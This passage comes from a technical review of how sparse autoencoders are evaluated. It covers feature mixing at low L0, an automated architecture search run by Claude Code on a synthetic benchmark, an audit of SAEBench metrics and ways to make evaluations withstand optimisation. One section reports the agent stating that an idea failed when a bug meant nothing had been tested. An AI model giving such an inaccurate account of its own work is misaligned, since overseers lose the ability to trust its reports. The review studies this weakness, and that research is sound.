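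The same pattern appears on a real model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier results, that matching pursuit SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed better than ordinary SAEs but did worse on sparse probing. Badly chosen probing labels could explain the lower probing performance on a language model, but they can't explain the synthetic result, where the true features are known.

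### An L0 that is too low

Matching pursuit reconstructs better because its encoder is more flexible. An ordinary SAE with too few active latents can also reconstruct better by learning the wrong features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this on small synthetic models whose true L0, the average number of features present, is known.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Features A and B have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a strength of 1 when present. A appears alone on 10% of tokens, B appears alone on 10%, and they appear together on 30%. The SAE can use only one latent per token.

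| | Correct directions | Mixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0.6)$ |
| Latent 2 | $(0, 1)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| Squared error when one feature is present | 0 | 0.36 |
| Squared error when both are present | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average squared error | 0.30 | 0.084 |

With the correct directions, the SAE has to drop one feature whenever both are present. With the mixed directions, it makes a moderate error on tokens with one feature and almost no error on tokens with both, which are more frequent. The average error is less than a third as large as with the correct directions, but neither latent represents a single concept.

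In an experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a lower MSE (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88). They prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum when the SAE's L0 is below the true value, so gradient descent moves away from it. In a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8 still learned mixed directions.

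When L0 is too low, every latent picks up positive amounts of the features that tend to appear with its own and negative amounts of those that tend not to. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct.

Researchers usually compare architectures by their reconstruction at a given L0. If that L0 is below the true L0, this comparison would rank a mixed dictionary above a perfect one.

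Because nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking the dictionary for signs of mixing by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between its directions. In the table above, this similarity is 0 for the correct pair and 0.96 for the mixed pair. On their synthetic models it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B it jumped when L0 fell below about 200, which was also where sparse probing performance peaked. They found many public SAEs with an L0 below 100 and conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. They recommend a higher L0 than the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues suggest.

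Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the similarity as one signal among several. On one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range, so it could be used to rule out very low values but not to pick the best one. Tuning to it would also be risky, because the KL-only SAE of Braun and colleagues did best on a related measure even though it was unstable across random seeds.

### Two days of search by Claude

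Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had trained logistic regression probes, which are simple supervised classifiers, to detect the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.88 for Matryoshka. Chanin set up the search to see how much of this gap an AI system could close.

Chanin installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a server with a GPU and wrote a task file that described the goal and listed some ideas. A simple script restarted Claude on the task each time it finished. In every round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE, scored it on the benchmark and wrote a report that it could read in later rounds. Chanin sometimes edited the list of ideas while the loop was running.

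By the first morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97, level with the classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The final SAE was a Matryoshka SAE with five changes:

- It starts training with more active latents than the target and lowers the number steadily.
- Its inner dictionaries no longer receive gradients from the intermediate ones, only from the full dictionary.
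- It sorts latents by how often they fire, so that a latent that learns a common concept moves to an inner dictionary instead of having to unlearn it.
- Its loss gives more weight to samples with a high error.
- Its encoder corrects its first answer once before the SAE settles on which latents fire.

Evidence from outside the search supports the first change. *Sparse but Wrong* found that SAEs learned the correct features when their L0 started too high and was lowered to the true value, but never fully recovered when it started too low.

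The fourth replaces the average of the sample losses $\ell_i$ with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

where $t$ is about 0.002. A sample whose loss is 100 higher than another's then counts 22% more. Chanin considered the improvement from this change minor.

The corrected encoder impressed him most. Claude had found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, the older field from which SAEs descend, that he didn't know. The paper trains a network to imitate a slow algorithm that refines its answer over many steps. In outline, Claude's version computes

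$$h' = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(h + 0.3\,W_E(x - \hat{x})\big)$$

where $x - \hat{x}$ is whatever the first attempt failed to reconstruct.

Suppose two latents have the overlapping directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions, and only the first feature is present, so $x = (1, 0)$. The first pass gives strengths of 1 and 0.6, although the second should be zero. The reconstruction is $(1.36, 0.48)$, which leaves a remainder of $(-0.36, -0.48)$. Passing this remainder through the encoder and adding 30% of the result to the strengths changes them to 0.89 and 0.42. The second latent has lost 30% of its strength and the first only 11%, so a threshold can separate them more easily.

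Claude and Chanin also tried more than three correction steps, separate encoder weights for each step, and a learned step size instead of 0.3. Explained variance went up, but the latents no longer tracked the true features well. Matching pursuit failed in the same way, and in both cases a more flexible encoder caused the failure. If the task file had set better reconstruction as the goal, the loop would have kept these changes.

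MCC remained well below 1 even though the latents fired almost exactly when they should. To find out how high it could go, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, so that no latent ever fired wrongly. Its MCC was only about 0.87, probably because the decoder mixes features that have no latent into the directions of related features. Suppose a parent has a latent and its only child doesn't, and the child is present on half of the parent's tokens with the same strength. The direction with the lowest squared error is then $g_p + 0.5\,g_c$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the true parent direction. At this width, an SAE whose latents fire perfectly can raise its MCC above about 0.87 only if its reconstruction gets worse.

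### What Claude needed help with

Chanin had suggested some of the ideas, and Claude found others in his existing research code. Claude found the corrected encoder and the reweighted loss without prompting. It tended to keep building on whatever had worked first, and Chanin had to push it to try something different.

Claude was also too confident about its results. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake after Chanin told it to check whether the code was running. Tan and colleagues saw a similar weakness in newer agents, which often misread their own measurements when searching for latents. In a loop that builds on earlier reports, such an error can rule out a good idea for all later rounds.

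Another researcher had run the same kind of search two weeks earlier with a group of Claude agents, which found a different solution and an F1 of 0.989. Their method works on a finished SAE and asks of each active latent whether the reconstruction needs it. The score for latent $j$ is

$$d_j \cdot (x - \hat{x}) + h_j\|d_j\|^2$$

which measures how well its direction fits the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. A latent with a low score is switched off. In the example above the scores are 0.64 for the true latent and 0 for the false one.

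A score of 0.989 can be valid even though it is higher than the supervised classifiers' score. Each classifier uses only the activation's projection onto one fixed direction. Vafaii and colleagues prove for a similar kind of synthetic data that when features overlap, no function of a single such projection gives the exact probability that a feature is present. A method that takes the other latents into account has more information. The two averages also cover different features, because the classifiers were trained on the 4,096 most frequent ones and an SAE's F1 depends on which features its latents match.

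### From the benchmark to language models

Chanin then tested the improvements on SAEs for language models, using SAEBench. The corrected encoder seemed to break with its step size of 0.3, and with smaller steps he couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. He thinks sorting latents by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but proving it would require training many more SAEs.

The difficulty is partly that testing is expensive. SAEBench scores vary between runs, so a fair test needs several seeds at several levels of L0, and even then one score may rise while another falls. Chanin estimates that testing a single change properly can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. He therefore hasn't established whether most of the changes help on language models. He did find that the step size that worked best on the synthetic model was a bad choice elsewhere, and he suspects that many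 of the high scores came from over-optimising for that one model.

A researcher who had worked on automated search for probes raised a related objection. An agent can try far more ideas than a person, so if it optimizes the evaluation score directly, many of its improvements will be due to chance. In that researcher's own project, a large early gain had come from chance. The team knew this because it reported its main results on separate held-out data. Another well-known automated search had ended with an "improvement" that was only a change of random seed.

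Chanin agreed that his own results probably contain a lot of this, but said the method would still be worthwhile if 90% of its output were noise, as long as the rest contained a real insight or gave a researcher new ideas.

Luck can't explain the main gain, though. F1 rose by 0.09, while the scores of most architectures on this benchmark varied so little between seeds that the spread is invisible on the published plots. Luck is more plausible for small gains such as the one from the reweighted loss. The larger danger, which Chanin named himself, is that a setting may suit only this synthetic model. Every round used the same directions, hierarchy and firing rates, so such a setting would produce a real and repeatable gain on the benchmark but none elsewhere. Testing on a different synthetic model could reveal this, but running more seeds would not.

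His defence also depends on how much it costs to sort the good ideas from the bad. A test on the synthetic model takes 20 minutes. If one idea in ten is good and testing each one on language models costs $1,000, confirming one good idea costs about $10,000.

Other searches have included a check from the start. In *Pando* (2026), Claude Code spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of an agent that does interpretability research. It could evaluate them only on models trained on decisions about buying cars, and the researchers checked each improvement on other scenarios. Compared with a simpler version from the same search, the final agent gained 1 to 2 percentage points in accuracy, mostly within the margin of error, and 3 to 5 points on an F1 score. The gains carried over to the other scenarios, which makes them more credible than a rise from 0.88 to 0.97, though they are smaller.

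*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) has AI agents try to improve SAEs on real language-model activations. An improvement has to hold on two families of language models, preserve the model's behaviour and use more than a small fixed set of latents. These conditions would rule out a setting that works on only one model. But the main objective is better reconstruction at a given L0, and when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary scores worse on this measure than an incorrect one. An agent could therefore meet all the conditions with latents that mix correlated features.

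### Follow-ups on varied synthetic models

After the search, Chanin planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties and test the improvements on all of them. No known study has done this for the SAE that Claude produced. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already tested standard architectures while varying the features' correlations, firing rates, hierarchy and strengths. Matryoshka generally had the best MCC and F1, and matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. But when strengths varied a great deal, the older SAE with an $\|h\|_1$ penalty had the best MCC. The ranking of standard architectures can therefore depend on a single setting of the generator.

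The closest follow-up is by Vafaii and colleagues, including Chanin. Their method, BeFOND, goes further than Claude's encoder by having no trained encoder. For each activation, it starts with a prior estimate of which latents are on and revises it over repeated steps, in which latents with overlapping directions suppress each other. In ordinary training, a feature that appears a hundred times less often gets dictionary updates that are on average a hundred times smaller. BeFOND's learning rule largely compensates for this.

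BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap between directions in SynthSAEBench, and its MCC declined only modestly as overlap increased. The decline was steeper when the interactions between latents were removed, so these interactions help the encoder handle overlap, as the theory predicts. Matching pursuit also refines its answer step by step, but it got worse as overlap increased, so the way an encoder refines its answer matters a lot.

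Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows results for dictionaries with 524,288 latents.

| | Training tokens | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Ordinary SAE (Matryoshka for probing, BatchTopK for RAVEL) | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope JumpReLU | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Another iterative method | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

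This is the best evidence so far that an advance on the synthetic benchmark can carry over to language models. The larger gain is on RAVEL, which tests the language model's own answers. The ordinary SAEs may have been undertrained, since they had fifty million tokens, a tenth of what the SAEBench SAEs had. But Gemma Scope had 160 times as much data as BeFOND and still scored lower. That comparison isn't exact, because Vafaii and colleagues rescaled the activations for their own SAEs. The differences in probing accuracy were smaller with five latents than with one. BeFOND also needs more computation for each activation.

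The method in the last row also refines its answer in steps, but it learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser and did worse than the ordinary SAEs, so repeated refinement isn't enough. Earlier attempts that Vafaii and colleagues review had mixed results. Adding refinement steps to a finished BatchTopK SAE improved its reconstruction but barely changed its probing scores. On the small model Pythia-160M, refinement improved results on some tests of selective intervention. Claude's encoder could still prove useful with a different way of learning the dictionary.

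BeFOND's success doesn't show whether Claude's changes overfit, because BeFOND is a different method and the follow-up varied only the overlap and the number of latents. Nobody has shown how either method performs on a different hierarchy.

### Ground truth about a synthetic world

GT-MCC and GT-F1 have no error in the usual sense, since the generator records exactly which features are present. But researchers want good dictionaries for language models, and a score on synthetic data is another proxy for that. In terms of $M = G + \xi$, the discrepancy $\xi$ comes from the differences between the generator and a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the generator's settings, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate and overlap. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks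 that nobody has thought to include.

The benchmark reproduces several findings from language models, including Matryoshka's strong probing scores, matching pursuit's weak ones and the near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. But researchers had designed those SAEs without the benchmark. Claude's SAE came from a search on the benchmark itself, which carries the risk of extremal Goodhart, so the earlier agreement was weak evidence about how the SAE would do on a language model.

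Changing the generator's settings would test for some of this, but every version would still define each feature as a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses synthetic data whose true features are mostly shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single latent can represent it, and there is no one correct direction to score a latent against. If some of a language model's concepts have such shapes, a method could score perfectly on SynthSAEBench and still describe those concepts wrongly.

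## Audits of the metrics themselves

When Chanin tried to carry Claude's improvements over to language models, SAEBench was often too noisy to show whether a change had helped. In May 2026, two months after the search, he published an audit of the suite, which he had helped to build. Chanin sets five requirements for a good score:

- It should rise with a dictionary's true quality wherever researchers know that quality, as they do on a synthetic model.
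- It should improve as an SAE trains.
- It should hardly change when the evaluator repeats the measurement on the same SAE with a new random seed.
- It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates from one checkpoint of an SAE to the next.
- It should rank SAEs in the same order under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents removed in SCR.

He checked six scores: sparse probing, its larger variant sae-probes, SCR, TPP, autointerp and RAVEL. No single set of SAEs could test every requirement, so he ran three tests. He repeated the evaluations on a fixed SAE, followed the scores through training, and compared them with known features on SynthSAEBench-16k, the synthetic model from Claude's search.

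### Measuring the same SAE five times

The table shows results for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, which Chanin scored with five seeds. Relative noise is the standard deviation divided by the average.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
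| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question. If a researcher scores two SAEs once each, how large must the gap be before she can conclude that they differ? For a standard deviation $s$, Chanin's threshold is

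$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than this about 5% of the time.

A gap of 0.02 in single-latent probing therefore means little on the original test, where the threshold is 0.035, but it is five times the threshold on sae-probes. The gain of 0.028 that Chen and colleagues got from adapting the language model is also below the original test's threshold.

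These thresholds are only a guide for other SAEs, since Chanin found that the noise can vary about twofold from one SAE to another. The thresholds also assume that each SAE is scored with an independent seed. Karvonen and colleagues wanted SAEBench scores to be reproducible, and researchers who keep one fixed seed evaluate all their SAEs with the same random choices. Some of the noise may then cancel when they compare SAEs, but Chanin doesn't report how much.

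Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula it falls to about $2.3s$ with three runs per SAE and $1.5s$ with five. (His text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which is more optimistic than the formula.)

RAVEL's low noise depends on averaging its cause and isolation scores. These have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but when one rises the other falls by nearly the same amount, so the average is more stable than either score alone.

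### The best of twenty equal dictionaries

Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally good SAEs, scores each one once, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen SAE's score therefore exceeds its true value by about $1.87 \times 0.004 = 0.007$ on autointerp, or 0.04 on SCR with 500 latents removed.

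An excess of 0.007 is less than half of autointerp's minimum reliable difference of 0.016, but that threshold is for two SAEs that the researcher picked before seeing any scores. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$, the expected gap between the best and worst of 20 equal SAEs is $3.73s$, close to the threshold of $3.93s$. The gap exceeds the threshold in about 37% of such searches, rather than 5%.

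Scoring the winner again with a new evaluation seed removes this bias, because the new noise didn't affect the researcher's choice. But an SAE from a lucky training run may still score high every time, and the researcher could then credit its architecture for an effect of the training seed.

### Similar SAEs and lucky training runs

To measure that kind of luck, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three training seeds each. The variants differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step sampled, from one to four. He then split the variance of each score into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint.

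For SCR with 20 latents removed, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variance and the variant for 15%. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Counting each setting of a test as a separate score, the variant's share exceeded 20% for only 7 of the 34 scores. These were MSE, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of live latents, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. The first three measure nearly the same thing.

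This is weaker evidence against the other 27 scores than it looks, because the four variants may be about equally good, in which case even a perfect score wouldn't separate them. The scores that did separate them also conflicted. MSE was better when sampling one inner dictionary in all three seeds, while sae-probes with five latents was better when sampling two.

Chanin also compared four SAEs with larger differences: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 and 100 active latents. The rankings produced by different scores were moderately correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. The spread in MSE between SAEs was 14 times its fluctuation between checkpoints. This ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and only 1.8 for autointerp. A developer who wants a clear signal will therefore be inclined to go back to MSE, the reconstruction error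 that training already optimises. But Chanin points out that a stable score may measure something other than quality.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained those four SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 checkpoints. After the first 100 million tokens, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluator removed 50 or more latents, up to the maximum of 500. When the evaluator removed only 10, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the rest of the run, which is three times the minimum reliable difference.

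*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapted SCR from an earlier method and introduced TPP. In a similar check, both scores rose on average during training. The SAEs trained for 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final value in the first 20 million. Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million tokens, so both findings can be right if the scores rise quickly and then slowly decline.

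Chanin writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but his trends can't show that. In another of his tests, an SAE with random weights and a normal L0 scored about zero on both SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed.

Requiring scores to improve during training assumes that training improves the dictionary. If training on reconstruction error eventually made concepts harder to separate, a valid measure of disentanglement would fall, and an auditor would wrongly reject it. The decline in SCR and TPP could in principle be a Goodhart effect of optimising reconstruction. This is less likely because autointerp, both kinds of probing and RAVEL, which also tests disentanglement, all rose.

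### Correlation with known features

On synthetic data, an evaluator doesn't have to assume that training helps. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, covering five architectures at seven L0 levels, and built synthetic versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present. Other tasks combine two or three features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" could correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter. The table shows each score's rank correlation with GT-MCC, the ground-truth score for directions.

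| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tends to rank worse dictionaries higher, possibly because a good dictionary has one latent for the unwanted concept, so removing another 499 mostly does damage, while a worse dictionary spreads the concept over many latents, so further removals keep helping. The synthetic test is also harsher than the real one, since 500 latents are 12% of these dictionaries but less than 1% of a dictionary with 65,000 latents.

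SCR correlates well with GT-MCC when 10 latents are removed. Even then, Chanin's perfect artificial SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so a search that maximised SCR would have rejected it.

Chanin also reports that this correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the synthetic model. This evidence is weaker because each version had only five trained SAEs, so moving one SAE from the top of a perfect ranking to the bottom would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.

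Chanin also ran TPP on features outside the 4,096 most frequent, which he assumed the SAEs had not learned. A valid score should not depend on how well an SAE handles these features, but with 500 latents removed the correlation was +0.71, higher than for the features the SAEs were meant to contain. This casts doubt on TPP's apparent improvement as the evaluator removes more latents.

Sparse probing did best, but it stops being informative when scores are close to the maximum. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A search on probing accuracy would then be selecting mostly on noise.

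Chanin judges sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores, and credits its 113 datasets and more careful classifier training. The synthetic tests covered a simpler form of probing, so the evidence for sae-probes is mainly its low noise and its ability to separate SAEs. It also misses errors in the decoder directions. When Chanin shuffled these directions in a Gemma Scope SAE, every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction. Both probing scores and autointerp stayed the same, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR fell to zero.

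His advice to stop using SCR and TPP affects a good deal of published work. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) judges its method by five scores, including SCR and TPP, each with 20 latents removed. The evidence against them is weaker at that setting, because SCR still correlated positively with GT-MCC and TPP rose slightly during training for three of the four SAEs. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) removes up to 100 latents, which reaches the range where SCR correlated negatively with GT-MCC.

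### Metrics fitted to other metrics

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tuned the number of latents to remove, increasing it until different SAEs had significantly different scores. They acknowledged that the best number was an open problem. Removing more latents makes the differences between SAEs clearer, but the resulting ranking can be wrong. Chanin found that the problems with SCR were worst when larger numbers of latents were removed.

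*CE-Bench* was tuned to a different target, agreement with SAEBench. It is meant as a cheap replacement for autointerp that needs no language model as a judge. Its test set has 5,000 pairs of stories, in which the two stories describe the same subject with opposite qualities, such as a very powerful computer and a useless one. The evaluator averages each latent's activation over each story. The score is then

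$$C + I - \alpha S$$

where $C$ is the largest difference in any latent between the two stories, $I$ is the largest departure of any latent from its usual level, and $S$ measures how densely the latents fire.

The developers chose $\alpha$ by comparing the results with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.55 without the penalty, 0.68 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.71 with $\alpha = 0.25$, the value they adopted. They used the same 48 SAEs to pick the rule for combining latents. Their other 45 SAEs had no public SAEBench scores, so the developers could not check the fit on SAEs they hadn't used for tuning.

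With so few choices, overfitting to those 48 SAEs is probably a minor problem. The penalty is more troubling. The stories alone give a correlation of 0.55, and the rest of the agreement comes from how densely the latents fire, which has nothing to do with the stories. SAEBench's autointerp scores already tend to rise as L0 falls. A developer could therefore improve her CE-Bench score by training a sparser SAE, and that would probably also increase absorption.

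Agreement between two scores also guarantees little about quality. Suppose autointerp had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, and CE-Bench a correlation of 0.7 with autointerp. The correlation between CE-Bench and quality could then lie anywhere in the range

$$0.5 \times 0.7 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.5^2)(1 - 0.7^2)}$$

which runs from −0.27 to 0.97. Fitting one score to another also copies its errors.

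### Noise, invalid scores and Goodhart effects

Suppose a researcher picks the SAE with the highest score, and it turns out to be no better than the others. Noise may have raised its score, in which case the score will probably drop when she measures it again. Or the score may be invalid, meaning that it didn't track quality even among ordinary SAEs that nobody had tuned to it. Measuring again won't reveal this, because she will get the same misleading value. The score may also have tracked quality among ordinary SAEs, but her search found unusual ones that score well for some other reason.

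Only this last case, where optimisation breaks a real link, is a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. The broader term regressional Goodhart includes selection on noise, but that noise exists even without selection. The difference matters in practice because averaging more seeds would reduce TPP's relative noise of 23%, but would only make SCR's wrong scores with 500 latents removed more consistent.

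SCR's correlation of −0.64 shows that the score is invalid even without tuning, since nobody had trained or selected those 35 SAEs on SCR. None of the SAEs that Chanin trained for the audit had been optimised for any of the six scores, so the audit can't show whether sae-probes, or any other score that works on ordinary SAEs, would still work on SAEs optimised for it.

The audit has other gaps. The training tests cover one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the four very different SAEs had one training seed each. Chanin left out the absorption score because it measures a single fault rather than general quality, so SAEBench's evidence on absorption relies on a score he didn't check.

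He also could not compare autointerp or RAVEL with known features, because autointerp needs real text to describe and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers it can change. Both scores have low noise and improve during training, but this doesn't establish that they track quality. If a search on autointerp produced a bad dictionary, researchers could not tell from the audit whether the search had made the score stop tracking quality or the score had never tracked it.

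## Designing evaluations that withstand optimisation

A score that works on ordinary SAEs may fail once developers train or select on it. Researchers have proposed several defences but have tested few of them under such optimisation. In the table, an optimised dictionary is one that developers trained or searched for using a score other than the usual reconstruction and sparsity.

| Defence | Failure it catches | Tested on optimised dictionaries? |
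|---|---|---|
| Held-out metrics | Gains only in the training target | Yes, on SAEs trained on output loss |
| Random and oracle dictionaries | Scores that reward a worthless dictionary or penalise a perfect one | No, only on ordinary SAEs |
| Supervised dictionaries | Weaknesses that all the candidates share | No, only on ordinary SAEs |
| Agreement between seeds | Objectives without a unique solution | Yes, on SAEs trained on output loss |
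| Several seeds and a fixed threshold | Lucky winners | No, only recommended |
| Hidden synthetic models | Settings that suit one generator | No, only recommended |
| Tests of the causal path | The right output by a different route | Yes, on SAEs trained on output loss |
| Baselines without a dictionary | Progress that matters only within the proxies | No, only on finished SAEs |

### Held-out metrics of a different kind

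A held-out metric is useful only if it can get worse while the training target improves. The rise in cross-entropy is therefore a poor check on an SAE trained to minimise KL divergence. Autointerp and sparse probing don't measure the directions that latents add, so a dictionary tuned on autointerp should be tested with RAVEL or steering, which depend on those directions.

In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, agents could test as many latents as they liked on their own texts, but the evaluation texts and the experts' latents stayed hidden until an agent had submitted its choice. The steering score subtracts the result from a random direction of the same length or from no steering, whichever is higher, so an agent gains nothing by merely disturbing the model.

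That score measures only how strongly the target concept appears, and the benchmark records damage to the text separately. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* shows why both measurements matter. Amplifying refusal latents made a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

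Held-out metrics also wear out if developers keep consulting them while they tune.

### Random, oracle and supervised dictionaries

A random dictionary gives a score a floor, and a perfect one gives it a ceiling. If a random dictionary scores 0.69, a trained one 0.72 and a perfect one 0.95, the trained dictionary has covered only 12% of the available range:

$$\frac{0.72 - 0.69}{0.95 - 0.69} \approx 0.12$$

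Another control is to test a dictionary on tasks it should not be able to do. TPP failed Chanin's test on features the SAEs were assumed to lack, but sparse probing did much better. For single features of this kind, its correlation with GT-MCC was only 0.01 to 0.23.

A developer can make the floor too easy to beat by choosing a weak null. Korznikov and colleagues trained their baselines on reconstruction error, so an SAE trained on output loss would probably beat them on output loss regardless of the quality of its latents. A fair null for that SAE would train on the same output loss while keeping its directions near random values.

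Language models have no oracle dictionary, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a substitute for one task. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The answer depends on which name appears once, which name appears twice, and their order. Makelov and colleagues used labels for these three attributes to compute a supervised dictionary, checked that it worked well, and compared SAEs with it.

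In the editing test, the evaluator tries to change an attribute, such as replacing "Mary" with another name, by removing and adding a few dictionary features. The effect should match that of swapping in the whole activation from a sentence with the other name. The test considers both the number of features changed and the size of the edit, because replacing nearly the whole activation would work with any dictionary. The features can differ between sentences, so an SAE doesn't need a latent for each name.

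The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's sentences needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text. A developer could therefore do better on this test by adding similar sentences to the training data, without improving the dictionary for anything else.

The method works only on tasks that researchers already understand well enough to label. An SAE that correctly described the computation in terms other than the three attributes could also score badly on the part of the evaluation that matches latents to them, although the editing test allows for other descriptions.

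### Seeds and thresholds

Training the same SAE from several seeds shows whether the objective produces the same dictionary each time. Agreement is often low even for ordinary SAEs. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur across seeds. Evaluators therefore need to compare a new SAE's agreement with that of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right. Principal components come out the same every time, and absorption lowers the loss in every run. A developer could also raise agreement artificially by starting all the runs from nearly the same weights. Some researchers already want to prioritise consistency between seeds, which would make it a target.

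Repeating training with different seeds can also reveal when a variant scored best by chance, which a single run cannot. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka variants, each of the three training seeds produced a different best variant on nine of the scores, including single-latent probing and the cause half of RAVEL.

The evaluator should decide how large a difference must be to count before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can look through the scores and report the ones on which her SAE won. With 34 independent scores and a 5% false alarm rate, she would expect 1.7 significant differences between two equally good designs.

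### Synthetic models that the search has not seen

Claude's search for better SAEs used a single synthetic model, so nobody knows how many of the settings it found suit only that model. An evaluator could also test SAEs on several private synthetic models with different hierarchies, correlations and firing rates, and give developers only the scores. An improvement that appeared only on the public model would be overfitting.

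Each score the evaluator returns reveals something about the private models, so a search with hundreds of submissions could fit those too. Limiting developers to a few submissions would slow this down. *Pando* is the nearest existing test, but it searched for an interpretability agent rather than a dictionary.

Private models also share a weakness with the public one if they all represent each feature as a single direction. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing on networks trained to play board games. The researcher knows the state of the board, but the network learns its own way of representing it, so the test doesn't depend on assumptions built into a generator.

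### The path as well as the output

Makelov and colleagues use a pair of tests that can detect some dictionaries with good output and a poor account of the activation. The sufficiency test works like output loss, but measures how well the model still does the task. To test necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep what the SAE missed:

$$x \;\to\; \mathrm{mean}(\hat{x}) + (x - \hat{x})$$

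If the SAE captured everything the task needs, this should hurt the model as much as replacing the activation with its average.

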